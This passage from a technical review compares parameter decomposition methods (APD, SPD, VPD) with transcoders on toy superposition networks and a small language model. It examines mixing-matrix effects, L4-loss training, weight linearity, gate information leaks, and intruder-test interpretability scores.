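The result also depends on how strongly training penalizes causal importance. With a weak penalty, several subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ became important for the same input. With a strong penalty, $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as it had under APD, but causal importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction got worse. Low causal importances and poor reconstruction are useful warning signs because a researcher can see them without knowing the right answer.

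### Functions spread over several layers

Both papers also divided the neurons among several MLPs in a row. The two-layer network had 25 neurons in each layer and the same 100 inputs. APD again found components that used neurons in both layers, but more of them computed two functions than in the one-layer network.

SPD found a subcomponent for each input in both input matrices, and 50 subcomponents across the two output matrices that were all important together. This run started with 400 subcomponents, so the match with the number of inputs is more convincing than in the one-layer case. The profiles were slightly too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. They also decomposed a three-layer network with 17 neurons per layer and 102 inputs, where APD had been too sensitive to its settings. SPD again matched the inputs one to one, but the results for both deeper networks varied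 with the random seed.

SPD therefore found the right pieces in every layer, but a researcher without the answer key would still need a way to assemble them.

### Where the advantage came from

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the network's low error to its residual stream. The direct path from input to output multiplies $x$ by $W_E^{\top}W_E$, which would be the identity matrix if the 100 input directions were perpendicular. But they are random directions in 1,000 dimensions, with dot products typically around 0.03, so every active input leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs.

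They define a mixing matrix $M = I - W_E^{\top}W_E$ to describe the leak. The direct path then delivers $(I - M)x$ and the full target is $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, which leaves the MLP with

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The 50 neurons therefore had two jobs, computing the ReLUs and correcting the leak.

A rough calculation shows how an extra job could lower the total error. The trained neurons read most inputs with positive weights, so for one positive input the MLP acts as the linear map $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. This map should equal $I + M$ but can have rank 50 at most. If $M$ is zero, all 100 directions of the target matter equally, and a map of rank 50 misses half of the target whichever directions it covers, which gives the naive error of 0.0833. With the real $M$, the target is larger in some directions than in others. A map that covers the 50 largest can lower the error to roughly 0.065,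 even if it doesn't correct the leak from negative inputs.

The experiments support this account. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP directly on $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and reproduced the original behaviour. The network also beat the naive solution when they replaced $M$ with random numbers, and its error fell steadily as the standard deviation of these numbers rose to about 0.03. With $M = 0$, the network did not beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. The neurons' reading and writing directions lay mostly within the 50 directions that $M$ favours.

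Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without the mixing. The error immediately went back to the naive level, so the mixing does more than help training find a good solution that would then work without it. They did not fully explain the trained weights, though. Weights they calculated from $M$ alone beat the naive solution but not the trained network.

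SPD's 100 subcomponents still describe $W_{\text{in}}$ correctly, since each one contains the weights that its input uses. The mistake was to interpret each subcomponent as implementing one ReLU function. The network also used the same weights to correct the leak, and it had no advantage on the ReLUs alone. A close match with the weights could not have revealed this error, because the expected answer was itself based on a misunderstanding of the network.

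Goodfire still says in its 2026 account of VPD that parameter decomposition can identify known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that operate on representations in superposition. The toy model of superposition supports this claim. The compressed computation network was meant to support a stronger claim about computation in superposition, but it no longer does.

### A different loss

A comment on the blog version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that $M = 0$, and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

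An idealized example shows why the exponent matters. Let one input be 1 and the rest 0. The naive solution has an error of 1 if that input is among the ignored half and 0 otherwise, so its average loss is 0.5 with either exponent. A network that passes all 100 inputs evenly through 50 dimensions might return 0.5 at the right output, with small leaks elsewhere whose squares add up to 0.25. Its squared error is also 0.5, so squared error doesn't favor sharing neurons. With fourth powers, the loss from sharing falls to about 0.063 because the many small leaks add almost nothing.

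When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network with squared error, they got the naive solution, in which the network learned half the inputs and ignored the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, all 100 inputs had nearly the same error, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

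They could also explain how the new network works. Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the best linear approximation to an inverse. In one test, they moved the activations caused by one input onto the codeword neurons of another, and the largest output always corresponded to the second input. The network returns only about 81% of each positive value, which keeps interference between overlapping codewords small.

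Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to rebuild most of the network: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and one overall scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss is 1.13 times the original's. Codewords designed by hand give about the same loss, 1.12 times the original's. The trained weights within a codeword vary in ways that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand.

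*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) also found that the loss had a large effect across 400 small networks. It measured how much features interfere under the best linear readout, relative to the lowest interference possible for that many features and neurons. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained on squared error, but within 0.02% of it in those trained on the fourth power of the error. Random directions come about equally close to the minimum, so the result shows that the fourth-power loss keeps every feature readable, but not that it arranges them especially well.

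The network's error without mixing is far below what computing 50 separate functions would allow, which is strong evidence that this one network computes in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions against overstating the network's resemblance to the theory of sparse binary codes, because the theoretical constructions include extra layers to correct errors and this network has only one layer.

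Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on the new network. The definitions imply that its output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, should not come out as a single block. A positive input activates only five to seven neurons, so a method can remove the parts of $W_{\text{out}}$ for the inactive neurons without changing the output. Splitting $W_{\text{out}}$ by neuron would need about six subcomponents per active input instead of 50. If SPD returned a single block, it would have missed a sparser decomposition.

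### Input directions that barely interfere

In the comments on the LessWrong post by Bushnaq and colleagues, the reader who objected to SPD's handling of the identity matrix also argued that SPD's result here would be uninformative even if the network did compute in superposition. $W_{\text{in}}$ reads 100 directions from a space of 1,000 dimensions. Since these directions are linearly independent, each input can be read without any interference from the others. Only the layer of 50 neurons has fewer dimensions than there are inputs, and SPD did not split the matrix that follows it.

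One SPD author replied that the input directions do interfere, since their dot products are not zero, and that a trained network might not learn the exact readout. The author accepted that overlaps this small probably don't matter much. After the commenter brought up the mixing matrix, the author agreed that the network was a less suitable test than they had hoped.

The commenter is right about $W_{\text{in}}$. Without the embedding, its correct split is one column per input, as in the toy model of superposition, and this split passes every ablation test whatever the weights are, even if they are random. Finding the columns shows that SPD's training works, since many other sets of rank-one matrices also sum to $W_{\text{in}}$. But it is little evidence about whether SPD can separate computations that share neurons.

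The new loss doesn't remove this weakness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their experiment with the original embedding in 1,000 dimensions and got the same solution, so the input directions are as easy to separate as before. Their narrower variant would be a better test, because it embeds the 100 inputs in 50 dimensions, where their directions can't be linearly independent. Its errors are still spread over all inputs, though less evenly. The researchers have not checked whether this variant uses the same codewords.

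The SPD author had a better answer about $W_{\text{out}}$. Reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise for little benefit, so a network that computes in superposition should often use the output matrix as one linear map. If it does, a decomposition should show only one map. The commenter also doubted that SPD could ever find more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, which it would need to do if a layer handled more concepts than that. The author reported finding far more in a tiny language model, but called the result very preliminary.

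### Do weights divide neatly among mechanisms?

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper and both later studies of this network, has questioned whether the aims of parameter decomposition are compatible. The method assumes that parts which add up to the original weights can also perform their own functions when the others are removed. Heimersheim calls this assumption weight linearity and is unsure whether it holds in real networks.

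The doubt arises because a ReLU neuron adds up several inputs, and its response to one depends on whether the others push the total above or below zero. Removing the weights for one mechanism may therefore change how the neuron responds to the rest. Heimersheim points out that the assumption holds in the toy model of superposition and in a small network that Braun and colleagues wired by hand, but only because each weight there belongs to exactly one mechanism.

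A two-dimensional example shows how the sum can fail. Take the matrix $5I$, which multiplies everything by five, in a network that represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart. An obvious decomposition has one part for each feature, $5v_iv_i^{\top}$, where $v_i$ is the feature's direction. But

$$5v_1v_1^{\top} + 5v_2v_2^{\top} + 5v_3v_3^{\top} = 7.5\,I,$$

which is half as much again as the original. Heimersheim doesn't count this against the method and agrees with APD that the matrix should be a single component.

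The commenter on the SPD post had also expected that, in general, if mechanisms share weights, their parts should add up to more than the network. The SPD author replied that the circuits' weights do add up exactly in the team's theoretical constructions of many circuits in one network, and that the author had been unable to find a general framework in which they don't. The author argued that activations can contain more features than they have dimensions, but a network can't have more circuits than weights. The constructions show that networks with weight linearity are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

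Bushnaq has also described a weaker requirement than weight linearity, which Heimersheim reports under the name mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. Mechanistic faithfulness requires only that, for any combination of them, some setting of the network's weights corresponds to removing that combination. Weight linearity adds that the weight change that removes A must be the same whether or not B and C are present. A network could satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one, in which case its weights could not be written as the kind of sum that APD, SPD and VPD are designed to find.

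The compressed computation model can't settle the matter, because an inactive input is exactly zero, so its weights have no effect on any neuron. In a language model, directions overlap, so the weights for an absent concept usually still receive a small signal.

### What a transcoder would probably return

No published study seems to have trained a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder on this network or its successor. The closest test is by Korznikov and colleagues, who used a different network with known parts. The transcoder did better than the autoencoder but did not fully recover the parts. The predictions below are based on the definitions and have not been tested experimentally.

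For a transcoder with 100 latents on the network trained with fourth powers, the sparsest good solution has one latent per input. Each latent's encoder reads $x_i$, its ReLU keeps only positive values, and its decoder stores the MLP's response to $x_i = 1$. Because the neurons have no biases, this response is proportional to $x_i$, so one latent reproduces it exactly when a single positive input is active. The MLP responds only weakly to negative inputs. Capturing those responses too would take up to 200 latents in total, one for each sign of each input.

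This transcoder would give the correct list of functions, but it would leave out how 50 neurons compute them. It has a separate ReLU for every function, so nothing in it corresponds to codewords or shared neurons. It would also compute the functions slightly more accurately than the network does. If inputs 1 and 2 share a neuron and have values of 0.5 and −0.5, their effects on that neuron roughly cancel, which weakens the network's response to input 1. The transcoder's first latent would still write the full response.

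SPD should do the reverse. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ contains one codeword, so the subcomponents would show which neurons two functions share. But they wouldn't directly show which function is applied to an input, because that also depends on the neurons and the output matrix. A sparse autoencoder on the 50 neuron activations could also find the codewords, since each positive input produces its own direction in those activations, but it wouldn't connect them to inputs or outputs.

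In the two-layer network, a cross-layer transcoder could make the same kind of mistake as in the XOR network. A single latent at the first layer could write an input's contribution to both layers' outputs. This would be sparser than using one latent per layer, but it would attribute all the computation to the first layer when half the neurons that perform it are in the second.

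## Which reproduces a small language model with fewer active units?

VPD reproduced a four-layer language model with fewer active units than transcoders trained in the usual way, by all three ways of counting. But VPD is trained on the model's predictions, and those transcoders are not. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on predictions too, the best of them reproduced the model at least as well as VPD, but only in the exact arrangement they were trained for.

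### The model and its decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their 67-million-parameter transformer on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 28 million of its parameters are in the layers, and the rest are in the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. The model's cross-entropy on unseen text is 2.71, so it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 7%.

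Each layer has six weight matrices, two in the MLP and four in attention. VPD decomposed all 24 matrices but not the token table. It started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still alive at the end of training. A subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance is above one millionth. An average token uses 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

| Layer | Subcomponents alive | Active per token |
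|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, eight or nine subcomponents are active in each matrix, although a matrix of this size can have a rank of up to 768. The totals in the table include attention, but the comparison with transcoders covers only the MLPs, so it uses different counts.

### Transcoders with standard training

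Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter components with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders that use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Each token has $k$ active features on average, but a difficult token can have more. They trained transcoders with $k$ set to 8, 16, 32 and 64 and with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features. As is usual, the transcoders were trained to minimize the squared error on each MLP's output.

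The test replaces all four MLPs at once, leaves attention unchanged, and measures how much the cross-entropy rises. A transcoder replaces each MLP's output with its reconstruction, while VPD keeps the same MLP but uses only the subcomponents that the causal importance function marks as needed. Each method's curve shows the rise against the number of active units. Each transcoder point comes from a separate training run with its own $k$, whereas VPD's points come from one decomposition with different cut-offs for causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they did not really train the causal importances for this use.

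Across the plotted range, VPD increased loss less than both kinds of transcoder for a given number of active units. This held for all three ways of counting, including by active parameters, where VPD is at a disadvantage against per-layer transcoders because its subcomponents are larger.

The paper shows the transcoders' results only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead. Its appendix gives numbers for VPD, where keeping every MLP subcomponent with a causal importance above zero raised the cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42, depending on how the test was run. A rise of 0.42 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a third.

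Such a lead could come from different training targets alone, even if the methods describe the network equally well. Suppose an MLP's output is the sum of two independent parts. One has a variance of 9 and no effect on later layers, and the other has a variance of 1 and determines the next word. A transcoder that can use only one feature and is trained on squared error will keep the large part, since dropping it would leave an error of 9 instead of 1, and this ruins the model's predictions. If the same transcoder were trained to preserve those predictions, it would keep the small part and the predictions would not change.

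### Transcoders trained on predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the first comparison was arguably unfair to transcoders, so they ran a second one. They trained new transcoders end to end to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with transcoders in place. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and VPD's training also uses it.

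When several MLPs are replaced together, one has to choose what the later transcoders receive as input. The study used three arrangements:

- **Error-propagating:** each transcoder reads the residual stream of the altered model, including any errors from earlier transcoders.
- **Clean-input:** each transcoder reads what the original model would have had at that point.
- **Single-layer:** one MLP is replaced at a time and the rest of the model stays intact.

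They trained per-layer transcoders in all three arrangements and cross-layer transcoders in the first two, with $k$ at 8, 16 and 32. They then scored each transcoder in all three arrangements. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy for the per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer ones showed the same pattern.

| Training | Tested in the same arrangement | Tested in a different arrangement |
|---|---|---|
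| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | No matching arrangement | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three |

VPD no longer leads overall. When errors could propagate, the best transcoder scored about the same as VPD. With clean inputs, VPD raised the loss by about 0.42, while transcoders raised it by 0.23 with 16 active features per layer and by 0.18 with 32. In the single-layer test, VPD raised the loss roughly twice as much as the transcoders trained for that test.

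The second comparison also used only the count that favors VPD most, the number of active units per module. VPD's 205 active subcomponents average 8.5 per matrix across 24 matrices. If the MLP matrices are typical, each MLP uses about 17 subcomponents, or roughly 66,000 parameters. A per-layer transcoder uses about 49,000 with 32 active features and about 25,000 with 16. Transcoders trained and tested with clean inputs would therefore probably use fewer active parameters than VPD and be more accurate.

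### Why the transcoders fail outside their own arrangement

A transcoder trained on clean inputs can raise the loss by more than 3 when errors propagate, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to less than a twentieth of what it was. An exact copy of an MLP would work with any input, so these transcoders must have learned something other than the MLP's exact function.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation. For example, the first transcoder might output 0.8 where the MLP would have output 1. If errors propagate during training, the second transcoder receives 0.8 and can learn to respond as though it were 1. It would then respond to a clean input of 1 as though it were 1.25. If it is trained on clean inputs instead, the second transcoder receives the correct value and can learn to supply the missing 0.2 itself. When errors propagate in the test, it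 receives inputs unlike any in its training.

This is good evidence against transcoders trained end to end as descriptions of individual MLPs. It is much weaker evidence against ordinary transcoders, which learn to match each MLP's output on the original model's inputs and so have no errors to compensate for. In this study, the ordinary transcoders reproduced the predictions less well, and the end-to-end ones reproduced them well in only one of the three arrangements. VPD's remaining advantage is that a single decomposition gave moderate results in all three arrangements. The end-to-end transcoders' better predictions also came with worse scores than VPD's on intruder detection.

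In the clean-input test, the later transcoders read a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the original MLPs, including the MLPs that the transcoders are supposed to replace. Part of the 0.18 score may therefore depend on the original MLPs. Only the error-propagating test shows whether a set of transcoders could run without those outputs, and in that test the two methods scored about the same.

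### Is VPD's stability a sign of faithfulness?

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's steady scores to its training, which removes parts of the network in many different combinations. For each token, VPD draws a random number from 1 to 24 and masks that many randomly chosen matrices. The combination in the main comparison, all eight MLP matrices and no others, comes up for about one token in 18 million. VPD was therefore almost never trained directly on this combination, whereas the end-to-end transcoders were trained on exactly one arrangement.

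The comparison also scores VPD with all unneeded subcomponents fully off, a setting never used in its training, which leaves them on at random or adversarial strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD could reach almost perfect reconstruction in this setting if trained on it, but that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. Both methods can improve their scores by training under the test conditions, which limits what either comparison can establish.

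VPD's loss increase varies surprisingly little with the number of MLPs replaced. Replacing one MLP should do less damage than replacing four, and for the transcoders trained on single layers, the increase was four to five times larger with all four in place. VPD's increase was at least 0.32 with one MLP replaced and at most 0.42 with four. Even more surprisingly, applying the same cut-off to all 24 matrices, including attention, raised the loss by only 0.23, less than replacing any single MLP.

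The paper does not explain this. The evaluations may have differed in some detail, such as the text they used. Or errors from different matrices may partly cancel when all of them are masked, so that masking only some leaves errors uncorrected. VPD would then depend on a weaker form of the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found in transcoders. Masking one more matrix at a time on a fixed set of texts, and recording the loss at each step, could distinguish the two explanations.

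A low score can still mean a substantial loss of ability. A rise of 0.23 brings the model's cross-entropy to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. VPD's increases in the MLP comparison are larger than this, so none of these versions comes close to fully reproducing the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not run the reverse comparison, in which VPD and standard transcoders are both trained to match each layer's output. They did train one version of VPD with an added penalty on errors in its hidden activations. The penalty lowered the mean squared error of those activations from 0.41 to 0.33, so VPD's usual training already achieves most of that accuracy. They report no transcoder error on this measure.

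### The unequal gates

Both methods need a gate that selects the active units for each token. A per-layer transcoder's gate uses only its encoder vectors and the 768 numbers that enter the MLP. VPD's gate, the causal importance transformer, has a width of 2,048 and takes 27,648 numbers per token as input, drawn from all four layers.

These dimensions give the gate about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the whole model and more than four times as many as all the subcomponents together. None of the three counts includes it. A transcoder's parameter count does include its gate, because the encoder vectors are part of the features. Someone who wants to know why a feature was active can look at its encoder vector, but for a subcomponent they would have to examine a network much larger than the model being studied.

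VPD's gate can also read later tokens, which the original model cannot do. The appendix specifies that the gate's attention runs in both directions. When the gate decides which subcomponents token 10 needs, it can use the activations at token 11, which reveal the word the model has to predict at token 10.

What an MLP writes at token 10 may matter only because a later token attends to it, so whether a subcomponent is needed at token 10 depends partly on what comes next. VPD's gate has access to later text and can drop subcomponents that turn out not to matter, which lowers the number of active subcomponents. A transcoder's gate lacks this access, so it has to keep everything that might prove useful. Part of VPD's advantage in sparsity may therefore come from the gate rather than from the subcomponents.

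A more serious worry is that the gate could pass information about the answer to the masked model. The choice of 205 subcomponents from 9,972 can carry more than 1,400 bits of information, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,277 takes fewer than 16 bits.

A leak of the true next token seems unlikely to have had much effect. VPD's training rewards agreement with the original model's predictions, which depend only on the text so far. If the gate were leaking the true token, the masked model should predict better than the original, but none of its published scores is below the original's 2.71.

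Information from later layers is harder to rule out. When the gate selects subcomponents for the first layer, it can read activations from the fourth, where the original model has nearly finished its prediction. Training rewards the masked model for matching that prediction. The gate could in principle use the later activations to select subcomponents that reproduce the prediction, whether or not the original model used them that way.

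### How far ablation limits the gate

VPD's ablation losses discourage this kind of shortcut, because the gate can guarantee that a subcomponent is present but not that it is absent. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a decomposition that splits one mechanism into many specialized copies and marks only the best copy for each input as important.

Suppose ten subcomponents are nearly identical, and each can produce the whole output by itself. If one is marked as needed and the other nine are fully off, the output is correct. With random masks, the other nine are at half strength on average, so the output is about 5.5 times too large. The resulting high loss pushes VPD away from this solution during training. The same applies to a gate that encodes information in which subcomponents it selects, because random masks bring back subcomponents that must be absent for the encoding to work.

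The protection is incomplete because training samples a tiny share of the possible masks, and its adversarial search runs only a few steps at a time. A longer search can find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that ruin the predictions. The comparison with transcoders doesn't search for such combinations, since it turns off everything the gate marks as unneeded.

One of the paper's case studies shows how misleading that setting can be. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that could predict this word with everything else off. They found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895 in that setting but less than 0.0005 under adversarial masks. The result shows that selecting from real parts of a network can produce an answer in a way the network does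 not. It doesn't show that the trained gate does this, because the search optimized the selection for a single sentence instead of using the gate.

A direct test would retrain VPD with a weaker gate. Separate versions could hide later tokens from the gate, hide later layers, or give each matrix's gate only that matrix's own input. SPD's gates were even more limited than the last version, because each read only its own subcomponent's response. If the number of active subcomponents stayed near 205 at the same loss, the low count would be due to the subcomponents rather than the gate. Another test would give transcoders a gate as powerful as VPD's. Neither experiment seems to have been published.

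The gate may have given VPD another advantage when errors propagate. The appendix defines the gate's input as the original model's activations and describes no other input for this test. If the gate kept that input, it selected VPD's active units using activations without errors, while the transcoders computed theirs from a residual stream that already contained errors.

Attention, by contrast, puts VPD at a disadvantage in the comparison. VPD had to find subcomponents for 16 attention matrices as well as the eight MLP matrices, and its training often masked both kinds together. The transcoders covered only the MLPs and always ran with the original attention layers. VPD's task was therefore harder than the test required. VPD also produced a decomposition of attention, which the transcoders lack and an MLP comparison does not measure.

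### Stronger transcoders and independent checks

Better kinds of transcoder may narrow VPD's lead over standard training. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several sparsity rules for cross-layer transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK*, using Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters. They found a weakness in BatchTopK when it shares one budget across layers and tokens. During training, BatchTopK picks the largest activations in a batch, but a finished transcoder has to work on single inputs, so it uses a fixed threshold for each feature.

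The switch raised the share of variance that the transcoder failed to explain from 26.98% to 29.04% because the thresholds were too high. They also lowered the number of active features across all 36 layers from 360 to 289. A rule that picks the 360 largest activations for each token separately left 27.07% unexplained. These differences are small and concern layer outputs rather than predictions. They give some reason to repeat the 67-million-parameter comparison with another sparsity rule, but little reason to expect the result to reverse.

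Changing the architecture could matter more. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the sparse features only have to represent what the linear path misses. Skip transcoders raised the cross-entropy less than ordinary transcoders at all three dictionary sizes tested.

But adding a linear path here could improve a transcoder's position when counting active features and still leave it far behind when counting active parameters. In the 67-million-parameter model, a full linear path would contain about 590,000 parameters per layer, all active on every token, while sixteen ordinary features together use about 25,000.

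No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. A hackathon project on LessWrong, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the same model and the released decomposition to fine-tune the model through selected subcomponents. The author got better results after switching to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is modest evidence that the description was accurate, but it doesn't show whether transcoders would need more units.

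In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use a method that finds only the subcomponents needed for chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large component. They applied it to transformers trained on the Pile, including one with four layers, and report that the resulting circuits were reproducible. Sharkey also co-wrote the VPD paper, so this work comes from the same research programme and is not an outside check.

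In both comparisons, having fewer active units at a given loss also counts as better. The commenter on the VPD announcement suspected that the most important circuits are active on many tokens. If so, a method that correctly kept such a circuit active would look worse on these plots than one that split it into rarely used pieces.

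## Are the units equally easy to interpret, and do they stay the same when training is repeated?

On the 67-million-parameter model, VPD's subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, as long as one ignores very small causal importances. VPD also ends up with roughly the same number of subcomponents however many it starts with, whereas a transcoder uses nearly its whole dictionary. But when training is repeated, an ordinary per-layer transcoder learns much the same units, while VPD learns rather different ones. This inconsistency makes it harder to argue that VPD has found the model's own mechanisms.

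### The intruder test

Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model as the judge for intruder detection. They report a chance level of 20%, so the judge must have picked the intruder from five texts in each trial. They used a transcoder feature's activation to determine whether a text activates it, and a subcomponent's causal importance to determine the same for a subcomponent.

A language model seems to be a reasonable substitute for a human judge in this test. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which introduced the test for sparse autoencoders, used both human and language model judges and found a correlation of 0.84 between their scores.

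The judge can also succeed for the wrong reasons. If the active tokens are marked, and four texts have about ten marks each while the fifth has one, the judge can find the intruder by counting marks. Bushnaq and colleagues choose intruders with similar activation densities, which should limit this problem but may not remove it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, marked each intruder with a pattern copied from the unit's own examples. Its judge was still right in 48% of the trials where the intruder's number of marks stood out, compared with 32% of the other trials.

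Bushnaq and colleagues show their scores as a bar chart without printed values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. VPD scored much better when they counted only causal importances above 0.1 than when they counted every value above zero. With the 0.1 threshold, it was competitive with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer. Transcoders trained end to end on the model's predictions scored lower than VPD.

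Together with the reconstruction results, this means that no transcoder in the study seems to have matched VPD on both measures at once.

### The cut at 0.1

An invented example shows why the cut makes such a difference. Suppose a subcomponent has high importance on texts about dates and tiny importance on an equal number of unrelated texts. If the test draws four activating texts at random, all four will be about dates in only one trial out of 16 on average. In the other 15, at least one of the four is unrelated to dates and looks as out of place as the intruder. Dropping the tiny values keeps the unrelated texts out of the draw without changing the subcomponent.

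The paper defends the cut by its small effect on the model's loss. Raising the cut from 0 to 0.1 increases the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95, while a cut at 0.5 increases it to 3.02. So the subcomponents between 0 and 0.1 contribute very little to the predictions on average.

This is a fair defence, and the definition of causal importance also supports it. An importance of 0.05 allows the mask to fall to 0.05, so VPD already treats the subcomponent as almost entirely removable. It is less clear why such values remain after training. By the end of the run, the main sparsity penalty on an importance of 0.05 is about 30% of the penalty on an importance of 1, so there is substantial pressure to push it to zero. Either these values help slightly or the training hasn't finished removing them.

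The paper reports no equivalent cut for transcoders. In one sense BatchTopK already makes one by keeping only the largest activations. But some of those are still weak, and weak activations tend to be harder to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* found that the texts with the highest activations were the most interpretable. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, written explanations of features also became less accurate at lower activations, though more slowly for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders.

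An additional cutoff would therefore probably raise the transcoders' scores too, though perhaps not by as much as it raised VPD's. A fairer test would raise each method's cutoff until it added the same amount to the loss, say 0.01, then compare the scores. Until someone does this, the near-tie between VPD and ordinary transcoders could hide a small lead for the transcoders.

### What a good score leaves open

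Many of VPD's subcomponents have a clear pattern. In the second layer's attention matrices, one is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Another is active on "it", and a third only on newlines and end-of-text markers.

The test works less well for units that are active almost everywhere. Two subcomponents in the same layer are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so hardly any text could serve as an intruder for them. Yet they are among the best understood in the paper. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the first greatly reduces that attention. The problem was milder in the Boltz-1 study, where the unit under test was active somewhere in the intruder text in 5.8% of trials, mostly those testing the most frequently active units.

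A low score can also reflect the judge's limits. Two other subcomponents in that layer are active just after the first token of a sequence, whatever the words are. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their automatic labelling missed this pattern, and a judge looking for a shared topic would probably miss it too.

Another difficulty affects only VPD. A subcomponent can respond positively or negatively to its input, and some appeared to do one job when the response was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative. Causal importance has no sign, so the test would mix the texts from both jobs. Some of VPD's lower scores may therefore come from subcomponents with two clear meanings. A transcoder feature with a ReLU avoids this problem because its activations are never negative.

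The test also does not measure redundancy. If a method returned ten copies of one coherent unit, each copy would score well. Cao and colleagues therefore add a diversity measure, which calculates how much the tokens that activate one unit overlap with those that activate another. Bushnaq and colleagues report neither this measure nor a test of what a unit writes. Without the second, a subcomponent could pass the intruder test because the texts that activate it are coherent, even if what it writes is unrelated to them.

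VPD's score also depends heavily on its gate, which determines when a subcomponent counts as active. A subcomponent's texts may therefore look coherent because the gate selects them well, even though the subcomponent itself responds to many others. The VPD paper says to expect some of this, because superposition makes a subcomponent interact with many inputs on which it doesn't matter. The labelling model is instructed to treat tokens with a strong response but low importance as background. Running the intruder test on the raw responses would show how much the gate contributes, but the paper reports no such scores.

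These scores also come from one small model, and Cao and colleagues found VPD at chance level on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B.

### Does a larger decomposition find more parts?

Dictionaries have a known weakness called feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, several narrow features may replace one broad one, such as separate features for commas in code, in lists and in dialogue. At the extreme, each training example could have its own feature.

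VPD's masks should prevent this, because they bring back unneeded copies of a mechanism, which makes the output too large. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). The number alive at the end stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction changed little. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 features kept nearly all their features alive.

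VPD did not split its subcomponents further, even though it had room to. This result is more impressive because VPD's frequency penalty favours splitting.

The main decomposition had 9,972 live subcomponents. This seems to contradict the range of 6,500 to 7,000, because the main decomposition is the normal-size run in the capacity test. But the higher count includes every subcomponent with an average causal importance above one millionth, while the lower count includes only those that activate at least once per million tokens. Taken literally, these definitions should give the opposite order. Importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent's average can be above one millionth only if it is active on more than one token in a million. Every subcomponent in the higher count should therefore also be in the lower one.

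Two explanations would fit the numbers:

- The capacity test may ignore activations below some threshold. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.05 on one token in a thousand would pass the test based on averages but fail a test that ignored values below 0.1.
- It may count only subcomponents in the MLPs, since the transcoders cover only those layers. MLP matrices started with 68% of all subcomponents, and 68% of 9,972 is about 6,800.

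The paper doesn't settle which is right. Either way, the comparison between the four runs holds if they all use the same count, although a threshold could hide growth among weakly active subcomponents. The paper favors the count based on averages, because very small and largely meaningless activations make it hard to choose a cut-off for a count that uses a threshold.

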